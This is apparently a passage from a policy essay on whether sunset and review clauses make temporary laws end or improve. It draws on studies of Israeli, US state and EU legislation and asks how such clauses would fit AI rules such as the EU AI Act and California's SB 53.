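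Scott Wallsten, an economist who used to advocate policy experiments, now doubts that they end when the evidence warrants it. In the Technology Policy Institute's *Why Policy Experiments Never End*, he argues that a new programme creates groups with a stake in it faster than it produces evidence. The US telecommunications regulator began planning an "experiment" in sharing radio spectrum in 2012, and in February 2026 the different sides still disagreed about how to measure its success. AI testing firms, auditors and trusted partners could develop a similar stake in restrictions on AI models. Wallsten recommends agreeing beforehand on the decision rule, the terms of exit and the burden of proof, but admits that politics often makes this impossible.

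### Do sunset reviews work?

Sunset clauses end some rules. *New Study Explores Relationship Between Temporary (Sunset) Legislation, Better Regulation* (Bar-Siman-Tov, 2017) found that most of the temporary Israeli laws it examined had expired, contrary to the common belief that such laws rarely do. But it also found little connection between temporary laws and better regulation. According to the Mercatus Center, several American states allowed most of the agencies and statutes that came up for sunset review to continue. That could mean that the reviews are a formality or that most of the agencies were useful.

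Emergency laws most resemble the June directive. Westminster Foundation for Democracy (2022) concluded that sunset clauses often fail to limit how long such laws last, and that the clauses' success depends on the quality of the review.

Estimates of the benefits of sunset laws vary widely. Knee Regulatory Research Center's *There Goes the Sun* (2026) reports that the Texas sunset commission has saved an estimated $1.1 billion since 1985, or $17 for every dollar spent on it. Archbridge Institute's *The Economic Effects of Sunset Laws* summarises a study by Tanner Jones and Ryan Quandt, who found that income per person rose by about 27% within ten years in states that adopted sunset laws. That is hard to believe, because it would make sunset laws one of the most successful economic policies ever tried, and the effect became much smaller when Jones and Quandt left out states without a good match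 for comparison. The study's more useful finding is that gains seem to depend on a credible threat of expiry. Among laws that put an end date on individual rules, its clearest success was Tennessee's. Cicero Institute's *New Research* reports that administrative rules there lapse within a year unless the legislature renews them. By contrast, a survey of international experience by the German foundation Bertelsmann Stiftung found only limited effects on regulatory burdens.

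Supporters also hope that an end date makes a law easier to pass. An article in Lawfare argues that permanent technology rules raise the stakes and discourage compromise. Underhill and Ayres (2022), in *Sunsets Are for Suckers*, tested part of this idea by showing 1,639 American adults a proposed health law with no sunset clause, an ordinary one, or one that depended on an evaluation. The clauses did not raise support overall. They made liberals more willing to accept conservative laws, but did not make conservatives more willing to accept liberal ones. Legislators may respond differently from the public, and nobody has repeated the test with AI laws. An end date is still worth including because it forces a review, even if it doesn't win votes.

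Review clauses, which require an evaluation but do not end the law, are common in the EU. *Ex-post review of EU legislation* (European Court of Auditors, 2018) found them in 32 of 34 recent laws from four European Commission departments. However, 69 of the 85 reviews the auditors checked for timeliness were late, by about a year on average. Even a timely review can go unused. In November 2013, before the Volkswagen scandal broke in 2015, a Commission review warned that official tests might understate cars' real emissions. The analysis for a new emissions proposal two months later did not take the warning into account.

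Under the Commission's guidelines, an evaluation should normally wait for three full years of data. METR reported in November 2026 that AI time horizons were doubling about every 3.6 months. At that rate, they would double about ten times in three years, so a review of an AI rule on this schedule would mostly describe models no longer in use.

As adopted in 2024, the EU AI Act requires the Commission to reconsider the lists of banned and high-risk uses every year, and to report on the whole law by August 2029 and every four years after that. California's SB 53 requires a state department to recommend each year, starting in 2027, whether to change the definitions of the models and developers it covers. *Trust but Verify* expresses hope that California's experience will provide evidence for federal policy. New York and Illinois have similar laws, but the same few developers operate in all three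 states, so comparing the states will reveal little about what the laws prevent. Both the EU and California laws stay in force even if officials skip a review or ignore its findings.
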